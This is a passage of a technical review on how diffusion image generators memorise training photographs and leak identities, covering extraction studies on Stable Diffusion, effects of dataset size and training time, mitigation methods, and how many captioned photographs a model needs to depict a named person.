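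The model's prediction of the final image normally settles towards the end of generation, but for samples that fall between clusters it keeps changing. Filtering out samples with high variation removed 95% of the pictures with repeated shapes and kept 95% of the valid ones. For pictures of hands, it removed 80% of the faulty ones and kept 81% of the good ones, in a test on about 130 images that the researchers had labelled themselves.

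A face between two people's faces usually looks like a third person, not an obvious error like a hand with seven fingers. If each person's photographs form a cluster, a generator could invent a person through mode interpolation.

### What these kinds of mixing could do to a face

None of these studies of diffusion models ran a face matcher on the generated images, so any conclusions about identity are inferred from their results. The experiments that compared parts of generated faces with real people used GANs.

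The two-point example gives a rough idea of the effect of smoothing. Suppose the two training points are photographs of unrelated people, and that blending the images also blends their embeddings. The 75/25 mixture would have a similarity of 0.95 to one person and 0.32 to the other, both above the EdgeFace match threshold of 0.2316. The 87.5/12.5 mixture would score 0.99 and 0.14, and match only the first person. Smoothing would therefore produce copies, faces that match one person, and faces that match two.

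With more training images, the result depends largely on who is in the group being averaged. Averaging a few near neighbours is almost the same as the anonymisation method k-Same, and has the same weakness when one person appears several times. Pictures of one person from a single event tend to be very similar, so they form a tight group, and tight groups get the most weight. Their average would keep the person's identity without copying any one photograph. If the neighbours are different people who look alike, the average would keep the features they share. Five people whose embeddings have a similarity of 0.2 to each other would each have a similarity of 0.60 to their equal blend, compared with 0.45 for five unrelated people. But the model measures closeness in pixels or compressed codes, so the images in a group may share little more than a pose or a background.

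A patch mosaic could in principle combine one person's eyes with another person's mouth. How recognisable the first person would be depends on how much identity information the eyes contain. In *Beyond Face Matching*, Leyva, Selvaraj and colleagues (2024) trained separate networks to tell about 9,500 people apart by the whole face or by a single feature. On a scale from 0 to 1, the whole face scored 0.39, the eyes 0.23, the mouth 0.17 and the nose 0.13. The eyes therefore contain a good deal of identity information, though far less than the whole face.

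The same researchers compared the features of generated faces with those in the training photographs. In the example they show, the closest nose and the closest eyes belonged to different people. A mosaic would produce this pattern, but so would almost any new face, because among thousands of people, the one with the best-matching eyes will rarely also have the best-matching nose. The faces came from StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL, which are not diffusion models. Scale also matters, because a five-pixel window can hold an eye in a picture 32 pixels wide but only a few eyelashes in one 1,024 pixels wide. It is unclear how much the windows grow with the image.

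Other studies test the result of blending without identifying the mechanism. *SynthProv* (Singh, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) traces which training identities contribute to StyleGAN2 faces. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) reports that a matcher could pair almost every image in the synthetic face datasets studied with a training photograph, although some pairs did not look like the same person to human eyes. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that the ten photographs closest to a generated face usually show six to eight different people. That would fit a face made by averaging its near neighbours, but also one that merely happens to lie among them.

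Some evidence suggests that individual people matter little when the training set is large. Niedoba and colleagues cite earlier work in which diffusion models trained on non-overlapping parts of the same collection generated nearly identical images from the same noise. Because the models had no photographs in common, no single photograph can have determined the result. This is weaker evidence about people, because different photographs of the same person can appear in both parts. CelebA, for example, has about 20 pictures of each person, so a random split would put most of its celebrities in both halves.

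## When training pulls generated faces towards particular people

Trained networks smooth the exact score, so they produce new faces as well as copies. The amount of smoothing depends on how many images the network trained on, how often the same image recurred, how large the network is and how long it trained. These conditions also influence whether a generated face mixes many people or stays close to one.

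### Extracting photographs from Stable Diffusion

The best-known evidence that large diffusion models copy their training images comes from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023). The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model trained on 160 million captioned images. They expected repeated images to reappear most often, so they searched for near-duplicates, defined as images whose embeddings had a high cosine similarity. They then used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images as prompts and generated 500 pictures from each, or 175 million in total.

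A caption normally gives a different picture for each starting noise, so the researchers flagged a probable copy when at least ten of the 500 pictures generated from a caption were nearly identical. Many pictures looked alike only because they shared a grey background. To avoid flagging these, the researchers cut each picture into 16 tiles and measured how much two pictures differed by the largest difference between matching tiles.

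The search found 94 direct matches and 109 near-matches, according to Slashdot's *Stable Diffusion 'Memorizes' Some Images, Sparking Privacy Concerns*. The direct matches amount to about 0.03% of the prompts, but this is not an estimate for the whole training set because the prompts came only from heavily duplicated images.

The researchers defined a copy strictly, using a distance that ran from 0 for identical images to 1. A portrait generated from the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" was 0.031 from a training photograph of her. A generated picture of Barack Obama was recognisable, but the researchers did not count it as a copy because its four nearest training images were all more than 0.3 away. They acknowledged that new, recognisable pictures of a person could still harm that person's privacy. In this report's terms, the pictures of Lotz and Obama both reproduce an identity, but only the portrait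 of Lotz is memorisation.

Nasr and colleagues also trained hundreds of small models on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. They extracted 1,280 training images, according to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), and diffusion models leaked more than twice as much training data as GANs. According to The Decoder's *AI image models generate duplicates from training material*, the researchers saw a higher risk for people with unusual names or appearances. One possible reason is that a distinctive face has few near neighbours in face space that a model could blend it with.

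### Why duplicates matter, and when they do not

The formula for the exact score gives every training image a weight, so a photograph that appears 50 times has 50 times the pull of one that appears once. Smoothing does not remove this advantage, because it favours tight groups of images.

Somepalli et al. (2023), in *Understanding Data Replication in Diffusion Models*, found that duplicated images led to copying when their captions were duplicated too. Duplicating the images alone had no effect or even reduced copying in the cases they examined. Copying is also much rarer in models that take no text, according to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*. A caption narrows the set of images the model blends. If a person's name appears beside only one portrait, the model has little else to blend when prompted with that name.

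### Newer models copy less, on old tests

Many developers responded by removing duplicates from their training data. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, still extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4. He found that even systems with deduplicated training data produced what he called template verbatims, which are training images reproduced largely intact but with some part changed. A program that compares whole images can miss these copies unless it first masks out the part that varies.

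Stable Diffusion 3.0 copied far less in a test by *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026). Only 39 of 500 prompts known to trigger copying produced an image that scored above 0.3 on a standard copy detector. Those prompts came from older models, however, so the test could not find images that only the newer model had memorised. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) notes a similar gap for SDXL, another Stable Diffusion model, which has few verified pairs of prompts and copied images.

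*Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduced a template that version 1.4 did. It still generated recognisable elements, such as a person in a specific pose, and the researchers could trace the distorted picture back to its source. A copy detector would probably not flag such a picture. The study did not measure whether the person in it remains recognisable.

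### How many images it takes to stop copying

The effect of the number of training images is easier to see in small models, because researchers can train them repeatedly and change one thing at a time. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes, for 100,000 steps each, and generated 500 images from each model. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to a training image was less than a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images.

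| Training images | Copies among 500 generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 100 | 483 |
| 200 | 401 |
| 500 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 |

The share of generated pictures that were copies fell from almost all to almost none as the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 images. A second model trained on 1,000 images made 6 copies, and a third, trained three times as long, made 24. The training set size at which copying mostly stops therefore depends on training time. These numbers come from one small network and one kind of picture.

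### Two training sets, one generated face

Counting copies shows when a model stops reproducing photographs, but not whether its new pictures still depend on particular ones. To test that, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, trained two models on separate sets of CelebA photographs, after filtering out duplicates. They started both models from the same noise and compared the faces they generated.

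When two models were trained on separate sets of up to 100 photographs, each generated a near copy of one of its own training images, so the two faces were unrelated. With 1,000 photographs per model, each face resembled a training image but was distorted in places. With 100,000, the two models generated nearly the same face, and it no longer resembled the photographs in either set.

Agreement between the two models shows that no single photograph determined the result, but a random split would put nearly every celebrity in both training sets. Two sets of 100,000 photographs use up almost all of CelebA, so someone with 20 photographs has only about one chance in 500,000 of having them all fall in the same set. Unless the split kept each person's photographs together, a pull towards a particular celebrity would appear in both models.

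In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, Pavlova and Wei (2025) repeated the experiment and got the same result with two other training methods. They then looked at the last part of generation, when little noise remains. They added noise to 200 photographs and compared the directions in which two models, each trained on a separate set of 100,000 CelebA images, moved the noisy images. The directions agreed closely at high noise, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.55 at the lowest level they tested, a standard deviation of 0.001.

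The divergence probably matters less for identity than it sounds. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, noise of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, far too little to change whose face it is. The outputs also looked similar at every noise level. The model removed noise about equally well from training photographs and new ones, which suggests that the divergence comes more from errors in fine detail than from a pull towards particular images. The experiment shows that two models can agree on the broad structure of a face and still disagree on the details.

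Another model was trained on only ten photographs. When the researchers added a little noise to a face it had never seen, the model seemed to turn the face into one of the ten. When they added noise again, the model returned to nearly the same picture. Its training images acted as fixed destinations, a pattern that the model trained on 100,000 images did not show.

### Quality arrives first, copying later

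A large network can eventually memorise even a fairly large training set, so it matters when training stops. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained models on between 128 and 32,768 CelebA faces, converted to 32 × 32 pixel greyscale images. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 faces and measured their quality and the share that were copies.

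They used a common test for copies, the nearest-neighbour distance ratio. For a generated image, the program finds the closest training image, at distance d₁, and the second closest, at distance d₂. It counts the generated image as memorised if

d₁ / d₂ < 1/3

For example, if the nearest photograph is at distance 2 and the next at distance 10, the ratio is 0.2 and the image counts as a copy. If the distances are 6 and 10, the ratio is 0.6 and the image does not count as a copy. Unlike a fixed distance, the ratio adapts to how crowded together the nearby photographs are. Researchers still use it, and *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) applies it to models trained on 4,096 CelebA faces.

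If a photograph appears twice in the training set, the test cannot flag an exact copy of it, because the copy is equally close to both. The test also passes many blends that keep a person's identity. For example, a mixture of 74% of photograph A and 26% of photograph B has a ratio of 0.26/0.74 = 0.35, just above the limit. If the embeddings blend like the images, a matcher would still easily accept this mixture as the person in A.

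In the main series, which used a network with four million parameters, image quality peaked after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training photographs. The share of copies stayed at zero until about 300 steps per training photograph, then rose. That threshold is roughly 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs and 3 million for 10,000. Between these two points, the model makes good faces without copying, and this period lengthens as the collection grows. By this rule, copying starts before quality peaks when there are fewer than about 330 photographs.

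Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying starts later with more photographs even when the model doesn't see each one less often. They used every photograph at every training step, so after a given number of steps all models had seen each of their images equally often. The number of steps before copying began still grew in proportion to the number of images. They attribute this to the shape of the exact score, which has a smooth part that is nearly the same for any sample of faces and a jagged part that depends on the individual photographs. Networks learn smooth functions sooner, and the jagged part takes longer to learn when there are more photographs.

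Doubling the width of the network halved both the number of training steps before it made good faces and the number before it began copying. The number of photographs needed for a safe period between the two hardly changed across the three network sizes tested, from one to sixteen million adjustable numbers. Beyond some number of photographs, which depends on the network, a model is too small to memorise them however long it trains. This fits a remark reported by Slashdot from Eric Wallace, who co-wrote the extraction study, that Stable Diffusion is small relative to its training set, so larger models would probably memorise more.

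### Drifting towards training faces without copying them

Models in these experiments don't produce copies during the safe period, but Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, found that dependence on the training faces begins much earlier than copying does. They trained 15 models, each on a different set of 1,024 CelebA photographs, again in grey and at 32 × 32 pixels. At regular points during training, they generated 512 faces from each model, with the starting noise and the random numbers at every later step matched across models. They compared the faces from all 105 pairs of models.

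The paired faces became more alike over about the first 620 passes through the training photographs, by which point two models with different training sets generated almost identical faces. After that the faces began to differ again, but the test loss, which is the model's error on photographs outside its training set, kept falling until about pass 1,333. For some 700 passes, then, the models became better at handling new photographs while becoming more dependent on their own training photographs. The researchers call this phase biased generalisation.

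Near the lowest test loss, some generated faces had features that closely resembled those of the nearest training face, without being copies. The distance-ratio test missed this resemblance almost completely, flagging on average fewer than one face in a thousand at every point in training.

Two models could also drift apart for reasons unrelated to their training faces, such as different random starting values. The researchers therefore gave pairs of models the same noisy photographs, some from one model's training set and some from neither set. Until the models reached their greatest similarity, a photograph's source made no difference. After that, the results for the two kinds of photograph diverged, as they would if the models were pulled towards their training photographs.

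They also built an artificial data set for which they could calculate the correct answer. It consisted of sequences of 16 symbols that followed a hierarchy of rules, some linking neighbouring symbols and others linking distant ones. The models first learned the simple, local rules, which any large enough sample of sequences reveals. The more complex rules required more examples than the training set contained, so the models then relied on patterns specific to their own training sequences, which still improved their predictions for new ones. The biased phase was wide with 5,000 training sequences, narrower with 12,000 and negligible with 70,000.

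The artificial data also show why the test loss doesn't reveal a model's overconfidence in its training data. Garnier-Brun and colleagues split the loss into the error relative to the correct answer and a term that measures this overconfidence. The second term averages to zero over new examples but not over the training examples, so the model can lower its training loss by becoming overconfident.

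Majhi and Bagchi found a similar bias with a different test. They mixed a generator's training images with an equal number of held-out images, which came from the same collection but were not used in training. They then counted how many generated images were closer to a training image than to any held-out one. To check whether that count was unusually high, they repeated it many times with the training and held-out labels shuffled at random. Of 24 generators that copied essentially nothing, 7 were still significantly biased towards their training images. At the 5% level they used, chance alone would produce about one.

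Comparing against held-out images is essential here. In a simulation, Majhi and Bagchi built a generator that had never seen the training data but placed its samples closer to the centre than real data. An older test strongly indicated copying because the samples were close to the training points. But they were just as close to the held-out points, and the shuffled comparison showed nothing unusual. Generated faces tend to lie slightly closer to the average than real ones, so the same false positive could easily occur with faces.

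### Why the middle phase matters for identity

A developer can search a model's output for copies of training faces and discard them. This search doesn't remove faces from the biased phase, yet some of these resemble one training face more closely than an unbiased model's faces would. If the resemblance is strong enough, it is identity leakage. Developers commonly stop training when test loss is lowest, which happens during the biased phase.

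It is not known whether the resemblance is strong enough for anybody to be recognised. A grey image of 32 × 32 pixels has only 1,024 numbers and lacks much of the detail that people and face matchers use to tell individuals apart. The study also compared images by their pixels, so two women with the same hairstyle under the same lighting may score as more alike than two photographs of one woman. Garnier-Brun and colleagues say that their measures cannot capture resemblance as a viewer would judge it.

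The small training sets also make it hard to tell a pull towards a photograph from a pull towards the person in it. If the researchers drew the sets at random, about nine in ten photographs would show someone with no other picture in the same set. But two sets of 1,024 photographs have few people in common, so this comparison comes closer to using separate groups of people than one with 100,000 photographs on each side.

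The result may also be weaker at larger scale, as it was for the artificial sequences, and commercial generators train on far more images than these models did. But commercial generators usually add guidance, a technique that strengthens the effect of a prompt. Garnier-Brun and colleagues suggest that guidance could amplify a slight bias towards particular training images, but they did not test this.

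### Removing duplicates and stopping early

Deduplication is the simplest remedy, and Wallace recommended it after the extraction study. It reduces copying but doesn't eliminate it, as The Decoder notes and Webster's template verbatims show. It probably has less effect on identities, because it doesn't remove different photographs of the same person. Suppose a training set contains 200 files of one politician, all copies of five photographs, and 200 different photographs of an actress. Deduplication leaves five images of the politician and all 200 of the actress.

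In experiments by Bonnaire and colleagues, stopping training early helped prevent copying as long as there were enough training images. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports a test in which researchers trained Stable Diffusion 2.1, a large model, and compared 200 images generated at step 8,192 with 200 generated at step 262,144. The images' similarity to their nearest training images doubled between those steps, and some of the later images were clear copies.

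A developer who also wants to avoid the biased phase would have to stop training near the point where separately trained models agree most. Finding that point requires training at least two models on separate data, and stopping there means accepting a higher test loss than necessary. The usual measures of image quality may not help the developer decide when to stop. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* points out that copying can improve a common quality score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), when generated images are compared with the same photographs the model copied.

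### Smoothing on purpose

Another remedy changes what the model learns. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* describes temperature smoothing, which evens out the weights of neighbouring training images when little noise remains. It divides the exponents in the weight formula by a number T, the temperature. In the earlier example, with training points at −1 and +1, a sample at 0.3 and noise of 0.5, the weights were 92% and 8%. With T = 5 they become 62% and 38%, so the nearest point no longer dominates.

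The researchers measured copying on photographs of 1,000 pet cats and 200 caracals, a type of wild cat. They counted a generated image as memorised if its distance ratio was below 2/3, which flags more images than the usual limit of 1/3. A standard model produced 128 memorised images in 1,000. Temperature smoothing cut the number to 4 in its two best settings and to 11 in another. All ratios in these three settings were above 0.5, so the usual limit would have flagged none of their images.

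For human faces, the study reports image quality but no count of copies. On CelebA at 64 × 64 pixels, FID (lower is better) rose from 7.25 for the standard model to 8.40 for a smoothed version that used an object-recognition network to choose which images counted as neighbours. With the same settings but neighbours chosen by pixel distance, FID was 62, so strong smoothing works only if the neighbours resemble each other in more than their pixels.

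The drop from 128 to 4 is a real reduction in copying, but blending improves the test score almost by definition. An equal mixture of two training images is the same distance from both, which gives a ratio of 1, but it can still match both people. Temperature smoothing could therefore remove nearly all the copies from a face generator while leaving many identities recognisable.

### Remedies applied to a finished model

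Developers can also intervene after training, for example by changing the prompt slightly or adjusting how the model uses it during generation. Majhi and Bagchi tested three such methods on Stable Diffusion, using 61 images that a benchmark lists as memorised. Without any of these methods, their stricter statistical test confirmed copying for 36 of the images. Random changes to the prompt made copying undetectable for about two thirds of the 36, rescaling the model's attention to the prompt did so for about five sixths, and optimising the prompt's embedding did so for all of them. These methods seem to work well against copies of whole images.

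Other methods switch off or remove parts of the network that appear to store a particular image. In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2025) checked separate regions of the generated images and found that copying persisted after these changes, particularly in the foreground, which in a portrait is the person. They also found that images generated from a single prompt can resemble a cluster of similar training images, which a search for one matching photograph would not reveal.

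Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) observe in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* that the proposed remedies are little used in practice. Most of the evidence for these remedies concerns the copying of photographs rather than identities. *LCMem* (2025), a study of copying in medical images, explains that copy detectors do not account for identity, so a different image of the same patient does not count as a copy. A developer could therefore apply a remedy, pass every copy test and still generate recognisable people from the training data. Testing whether a remedy protects identity would require photographs labelled with names, a data split that keeps each person's photographs together, and a face matcher. The matcher's results need careful interpretation because it can also report matches with people who were not in the generator's training data.

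## How many photographs a model needs before it can depict a named person

When a prompt names a person, the likeness depends on whether training linked that name to a face. In the Stable Diffusion models that researchers have tested, that link seems to need a few hundred captioned photographs of the person. A generated face can also resemble someone in the training data even if nobody asked for that person.

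### How captions link a name to a face

A text-to-image model trains on captioned pictures. A network called a text encoder turns each caption into numbers, which the image network receives along with the picture with noise added. If the caption names the actor Samuel L. Jackson, the image network can estimate the noise more accurately by using the name to predict his face. Each photograph captioned with his name therefore slightly strengthens the link between the name and the face.

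A name, like any caption, narrows the set of images that the model blends. If most of those images show the same person, the result is an average of that person's photographs and keeps their identity, whereas a blend made without a prompt can draw on photographs of anybody. The training photographs of Jackson vary a lot in age, hair and beard, but the pictures Stable Diffusion generates from his name show one version of him, middle-aged and bald with little or no beard.

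### Counting, generating and scoring

The imitation threshold is the number of training images of a person above which a text-to-image model can depict that person recognisably. The direct way to find it would be to train a model again and again with more photographs of the same person each time. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, put the cost of doing this at about $10 million for a person with 100,000 images. They instead compared different people within one finished model, in five steps:

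1. They chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians. Some had no images in the training data, and Donald Trump had about 362,000.
2. They counted each person's training images. A search tool found the captions containing the name, and a face recognition network compared the faces in up to 100,000 of those images with as many as ten reference photographs of the person. An image counted if its similarity to any reference photograph exceeded 0.46.
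3. They generated 1,000 images per person, 200 from each of five prompts such as "Close-up headshot of X".
4. They scored each person by the average cosine similarity between the generated faces and the ten training photographs most similar to them. Comparing with all the training photographs would have penalised the model for showing only one version of Jackson.
5. They sorted the people by image count and ran a change detection algorithm, which looks for places where the average of a sequence shifts. The first shift was the imitation threshold.

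As an example of the last step, suppose six people, in order of image count, score 0.02, 0.04, 0.03, 0.15, 0.17 and 0.16. Using one average for all six, 0.095, gives a total squared error of 0.026. Using separate averages for the first three and the last three, 0.03 and 0.16, reduces the error to 0.0004. The algorithm would therefore place the change between the third and fourth person, and the image count there would be the threshold.

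The second step matters because, on average, only 60% of the images contained the person or art style named in their captions. The reference photographs also needed checking by hand. For Miguel Bezos, all the faces that the program had selected from a web search belonged to Jeff Bezos.

The count omits photographs that show a person without naming them. To see how many it missed, the researchers searched 100,000 random training images for ten very famous people. They found 52 images of Abraham Lincoln, only one with his name in the caption, and concluded that the omission was negligible because the other 51 are 0.051% of the sample. But 0.051% of the whole collection of 2.3 billion images is 1.17 million, compared with about 71,000 in the count for Lincoln. Some of the 51 may be false matches. The sample is also too small to detect omissions for people near the threshold, since each image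 in it represents 23,000 in the collection.

Captioned photographs are probably the right ones to count when studying how a model links a name to a face. But this count leaves out uncaptioned photographs, so a person below the imitation threshold may have many more photographs in the training data than were counted. The uncaptioned ones could still make a model's output resemble that person when the prompt doesn't name them.

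### The estimates

The published version of *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth model and revises the numbers. It averages its estimates over 1,000 random subsets of the people.

| Model | Images in the training collection | Celebrities, 2024 | Politicians, 2024 | Celebrities, 2025 | Politicians, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 364 | 234 | 399 | 284 |
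| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 364 | 234 | 371 | 302 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 527 | 369 | 617 | 385 |
| Latent diffusion model (LDM) | 400 million | – | – | 626 | 449 |

The published table gives an error of ±3 images for the 399, while the text gives ±85. The two figures are consistent if 85 is the spread across the subsets, because dividing it by the square root of 1,000 gives 2.7. The larger figure better reflects how much the threshold depends on which celebrities are in the set. The 2024 and 2025 estimates for Stable Diffusion 1.1 agree within that larger margin.

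A person's share of the training data does not seem to determine the threshold. If it did, the threshold for LDM should be nearly six times lower than for Stable Diffusion 1.1, since LDM's training collection is that much smaller, but LDM's threshold is higher. Verma and colleagues attribute the higher threshold of Stable Diffusion 2.1 to its different text encoder. In support, they found that versions 1.1 to 1.5, which share an encoder, all had thresholds of 234 or 252 for politicians.

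A model does not necessarily produce a good likeness of a person just above the threshold. Politicians above the threshold in Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.26 on average, well below the 0.46 that a training photograph needed to count as the same person. Scores also keep rising as the number of images grows, and in Stable Diffusion 1.5 the algorithm found a second jump at 8,571 images for celebrities and 4,688 for politicians.

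To check the scores against human judgement, the researchers asked 15 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how closely generated images of 40 celebrities resembled real photographs. Half of the celebrities had image counts below the threshold. The rank correlation between ratings and scores was 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order. If a rating of 3 or more counts as a successful depiction, the ratings agreed with the threshold for 33 of the 40 celebrities (82.5%).

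This is good evidence that the scores track what people see, but weaker evidence for the exact threshold. The celebrities' counts range from zero to hundreds of thousands, and many are far from 364, so a threshold of 250 or 600 might have agreed with the ratings about as well.

### Aliases and group photographs

Some people scored much higher than expected from their image counts. The actress Thandiwe Newton had 172 images, below the threshold, but scored 0.26, while celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. She is also known as Thandie Newton, and including images found under that spelling raised her count to 12,349. The text encoder represents the two spellings almost identically, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, so photographs captioned with one spelling evidently also help the model respond to the other. Verma and colleagues found that most of the other celebrities with low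 counts and high scores also had an alias.

Counting photographs by name therefore gives a lower bound. Someone who wants to know whether a model can depict them would also have to search for nicknames, former names and common misspellings.

Other people scored lower than expected, and few of their images showed them alone. Cacee Cobb appeared alone in only 6 of 706 images, Sofia Hellqvist in 67 of 1,296, and Charli D'Amelio in 82 of 472. When a caption names one person in a picture of four, the network has no direct way to tell which face the name belongs to. It might still learn the right face if the other people changed from picture to picture, because only the named person would appear in all of them. But if the same friend appeared in most of the pictures, the name would fit both faces equally well.

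This could also explain why politicians have a lower threshold than celebrities. Among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians appeared alone in about twice as many pictures as celebrities did. But in the published version, Verma and colleagues say that group photographs explain only about 20% of the people with many images and low scores, and they found no common cause for the rest.

The counting procedure doesn't remove repeated files, so a high count could consist largely of copies. The model might then reproduce one photograph, as it did with the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, without being able to depict the person in new images.

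### Do different people make a fair comparison?

The method assumes that if a person with 100 images had 400, they would score like someone who already has 400. To test this, the researchers compared people whose counts differed by fewer than ten images and found an average difference in score of 0.0007 for celebrities and 0.0023 for politicians. Positive and negative differences can cancel in these averages, as the negative values for art styles show. People with such close counts are also concentrated at the bottom of the range, where 28 celebrities have no images and nearly everyone scores close to zero. The test therefore shows little about people near the threshold, where two scores can differ widely, as in Newton's case.

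In a more direct test, included in the published version, Verma and colleagues chose ten politicians who became well known only after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was released, including Javier Milei. They fine-tuned the model (continued its training) on 50 to 800 photographs of a politician mixed with 10,000 random images from the original collection.

| Photographs of each politician | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 400 | 600 | 800 |
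|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The researchers counted a politician as successfully depicted at a score of 0.26, the average for politicians above the threshold in the original model. Fine-tuning reached this score with 250 photographs, close to the 234 they had estimated by comparing different people.

This is the best evidence that adding photographs causes the likeness, because the researchers controlled the number. The evidence for a threshold near 250 is less convincing, because the score rises gradually and its largest step in the table is between 50 and 100 photographs. A pass mark of 0.20 would put the threshold at about 175 photographs, and a pass mark of 0.30 would put it at about 450.

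The training conditions also differ. A politician with 250 photographs appears in roughly one image in 40 or 50 during fine-tuning, but would appear in one in nine million in the original collection. The lower end of the curve suggests that this difference affects the scores. Celebrities with about 170 images in the original data scored 0.01 and 0.04, while the politicians reached 0.19 after fine-tuning on 150.

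Another experiment tested whether every photograph contributes equally. For each of five politicians, the researchers drew 20 random sets of 400 photographs and fine-tuned on each set. The standard deviation of each politician's scores was only 0.02 or 0.03. But large random sets from the same pool would contain similar proportions of portraits and group shots, so they would give similar scores even if a portrait contributed ten times as much as a group shot.

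Even if a person appears in fewer training images than these thresholds, someone can still fine-tune a model to depict them. Methods such as DreamBooth adapt a finished model to a new subject from very few pictures, and Verma and colleagues exclude them from their estimates. The threshold applies only to models as released, so it does not support the conclusion in the first version of the study that models "cannot imitate" anything with fewer than 200 training images.

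### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for the image generators of 2025 or 2026. The counting step requires access to the training data, which most developers no longer disclose in full.

Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, studied four somewhat newer models, using fame, measured by Wikipedia page views, as a rough substitute for counting images. They chose 1,269 public figures, ranging from Shakira to people few readers have heard of, then generated four images from each name and compared them with the person's Wikipedia photograph.

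All four models produced better likenesses of more famous people, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53. But a larger, newer model can be worse at depicting people by name. For the actress Casey Wilson, two versions of SDXL scored above 0.37, while two versions of Flux.1, a 2024 model with more than three times as many parameters, scored below 0.07 and produced generic faces.

Alper and colleagues report speculation among some users that the developers of Flux replaced the original captions with machine-written descriptions or removed personal names. Either change would weaken the link between names and faces but leave the photographs in the training data. A model that fails to depict a person by name could still generate their face without the name, so a test that relies on names may miss identity leakage.

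Their human check also gives reason for caution about the face networks behind all these scores. For 100 celebrities, the network's scores correlated with people's similarity ratings at 0.56, lower than the 0.85 in the study of thresholds. The correlation was 0.74 for White celebrities and 0.36 for Asian ones. An imitation threshold estimated mostly from White celebrities might not hold for other groups.

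### What an unfamiliar name produces

A model trained on too few photographs of a person to learn their face still generates a face when prompted with their name. Alper and colleagues examined these faces by pairing each real name with a similar invented one, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. In their examples, the famous names produce the celebrities and the invented names produce other people.

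They also measured how much the four pictures for a name vary. With **e**₁ to **e**₄ as the embeddings, each of length 1, and **ē** as their average, the dispersion is

δ = (|**e**₁ − **ē**|² + … + |**e**₄ − **ē**|²) / 4

The dispersion of the four embeddings equals 0.75 × (1 − c), where c is the average similarity between pairs of pictures. It is 0 if the embeddings are identical and 0.75 if they are perpendicular, as expected for four strangers. A known name should have a low dispersion because the model keeps producing the same person. In SDXL, the invented names averaged 0.58, a similarity of about 0.23, so pictures for an unfamiliar name vary a lot but resemble each other more than unrelated people do.

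Much of that shared appearance seems to come from cues in the name. When the researchers blended several faces generated from one unfamiliar name, the result had the sex, ethnicity and age that the name suggests. "Gertrude Schwartz" and "Mehmet Demir", for example, produced very different faces.

An invented name often produces nearly the same face as some other name. The researchers compared each invented name's average embedding with those of the other names in the collection, and the closest had an average similarity of 0.54. Averaging four pictures inflates such scores. If both names have the typical dispersion of 0.58, the similarity between a picture for one name and a picture for its nearest neighbour is about 0.54 × 0.42 = 0.23, the same as between two pictures for one name. This comparison somewhat overstates the similarity between names, because the nearest neighbour comes from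 a large pool and every name used the same four patterns of starting noise.

Models depict little-known real people much as they depict invented ones. For the least famous tenth of the public figures, a classifier using both measures was close to guessing at telling the real name from the invented one. The model evidently generates a generic face for these people, and any resemblance to the actual person would be a coincidence. Among the more famous half, the classifier was right 90% of the time for SDXL, which suggests that a near-miss spelling rarely produces the celebrity. Newton's case does not contradict this, because her two spellings differ by only one letter and both appear in captions of her photographs.

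Names between these extremes may produce intermediate results. In the fine-tuning experiment, 100 photographs gave an average score of 0.16, which is consistent with two explanations. The model may have mixed the person into a generic face, giving every picture a faint likeness. Or it may have switched between the person's face and a generic one, so that about a third of the pictures showed the person clearly, with a score near 0.5, and the rest not at all.

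No one seems to have tested directly whether a model given an unfamiliar name blends the faces of people with similar names. The idea is plausible because text encoders give similar names similar embeddings, and researchers have created new faces by combining the embeddings of celebrity names. A face generated for "Jolie Fuster" might partly resemble both Jodie Foster and Angelina Jolie. The dispersion measure can't test this because it compares the generated faces only with one another, not with photographs of everyone who has a similar name.

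The case of two people with exactly the same name is also untested. Alper and colleagues give the example of Michael Jordan, the name of both a basketball player and a well-known machine learning researcher. Captions that contain only the name don't distinguish the two men, and there are far more photographs of the player, so a prompt meant for the researcher would probably depict the player.

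## Building an absent person from combinations of others

A model trained on too few captioned photographs of someone can't depict them from their name, but it can often produce a likeness once a user supplies a photograph. If the model can represent a wide enough range of faces, some combination of features it learned from other people will come close to the person's face, and the software only has to find that combination.

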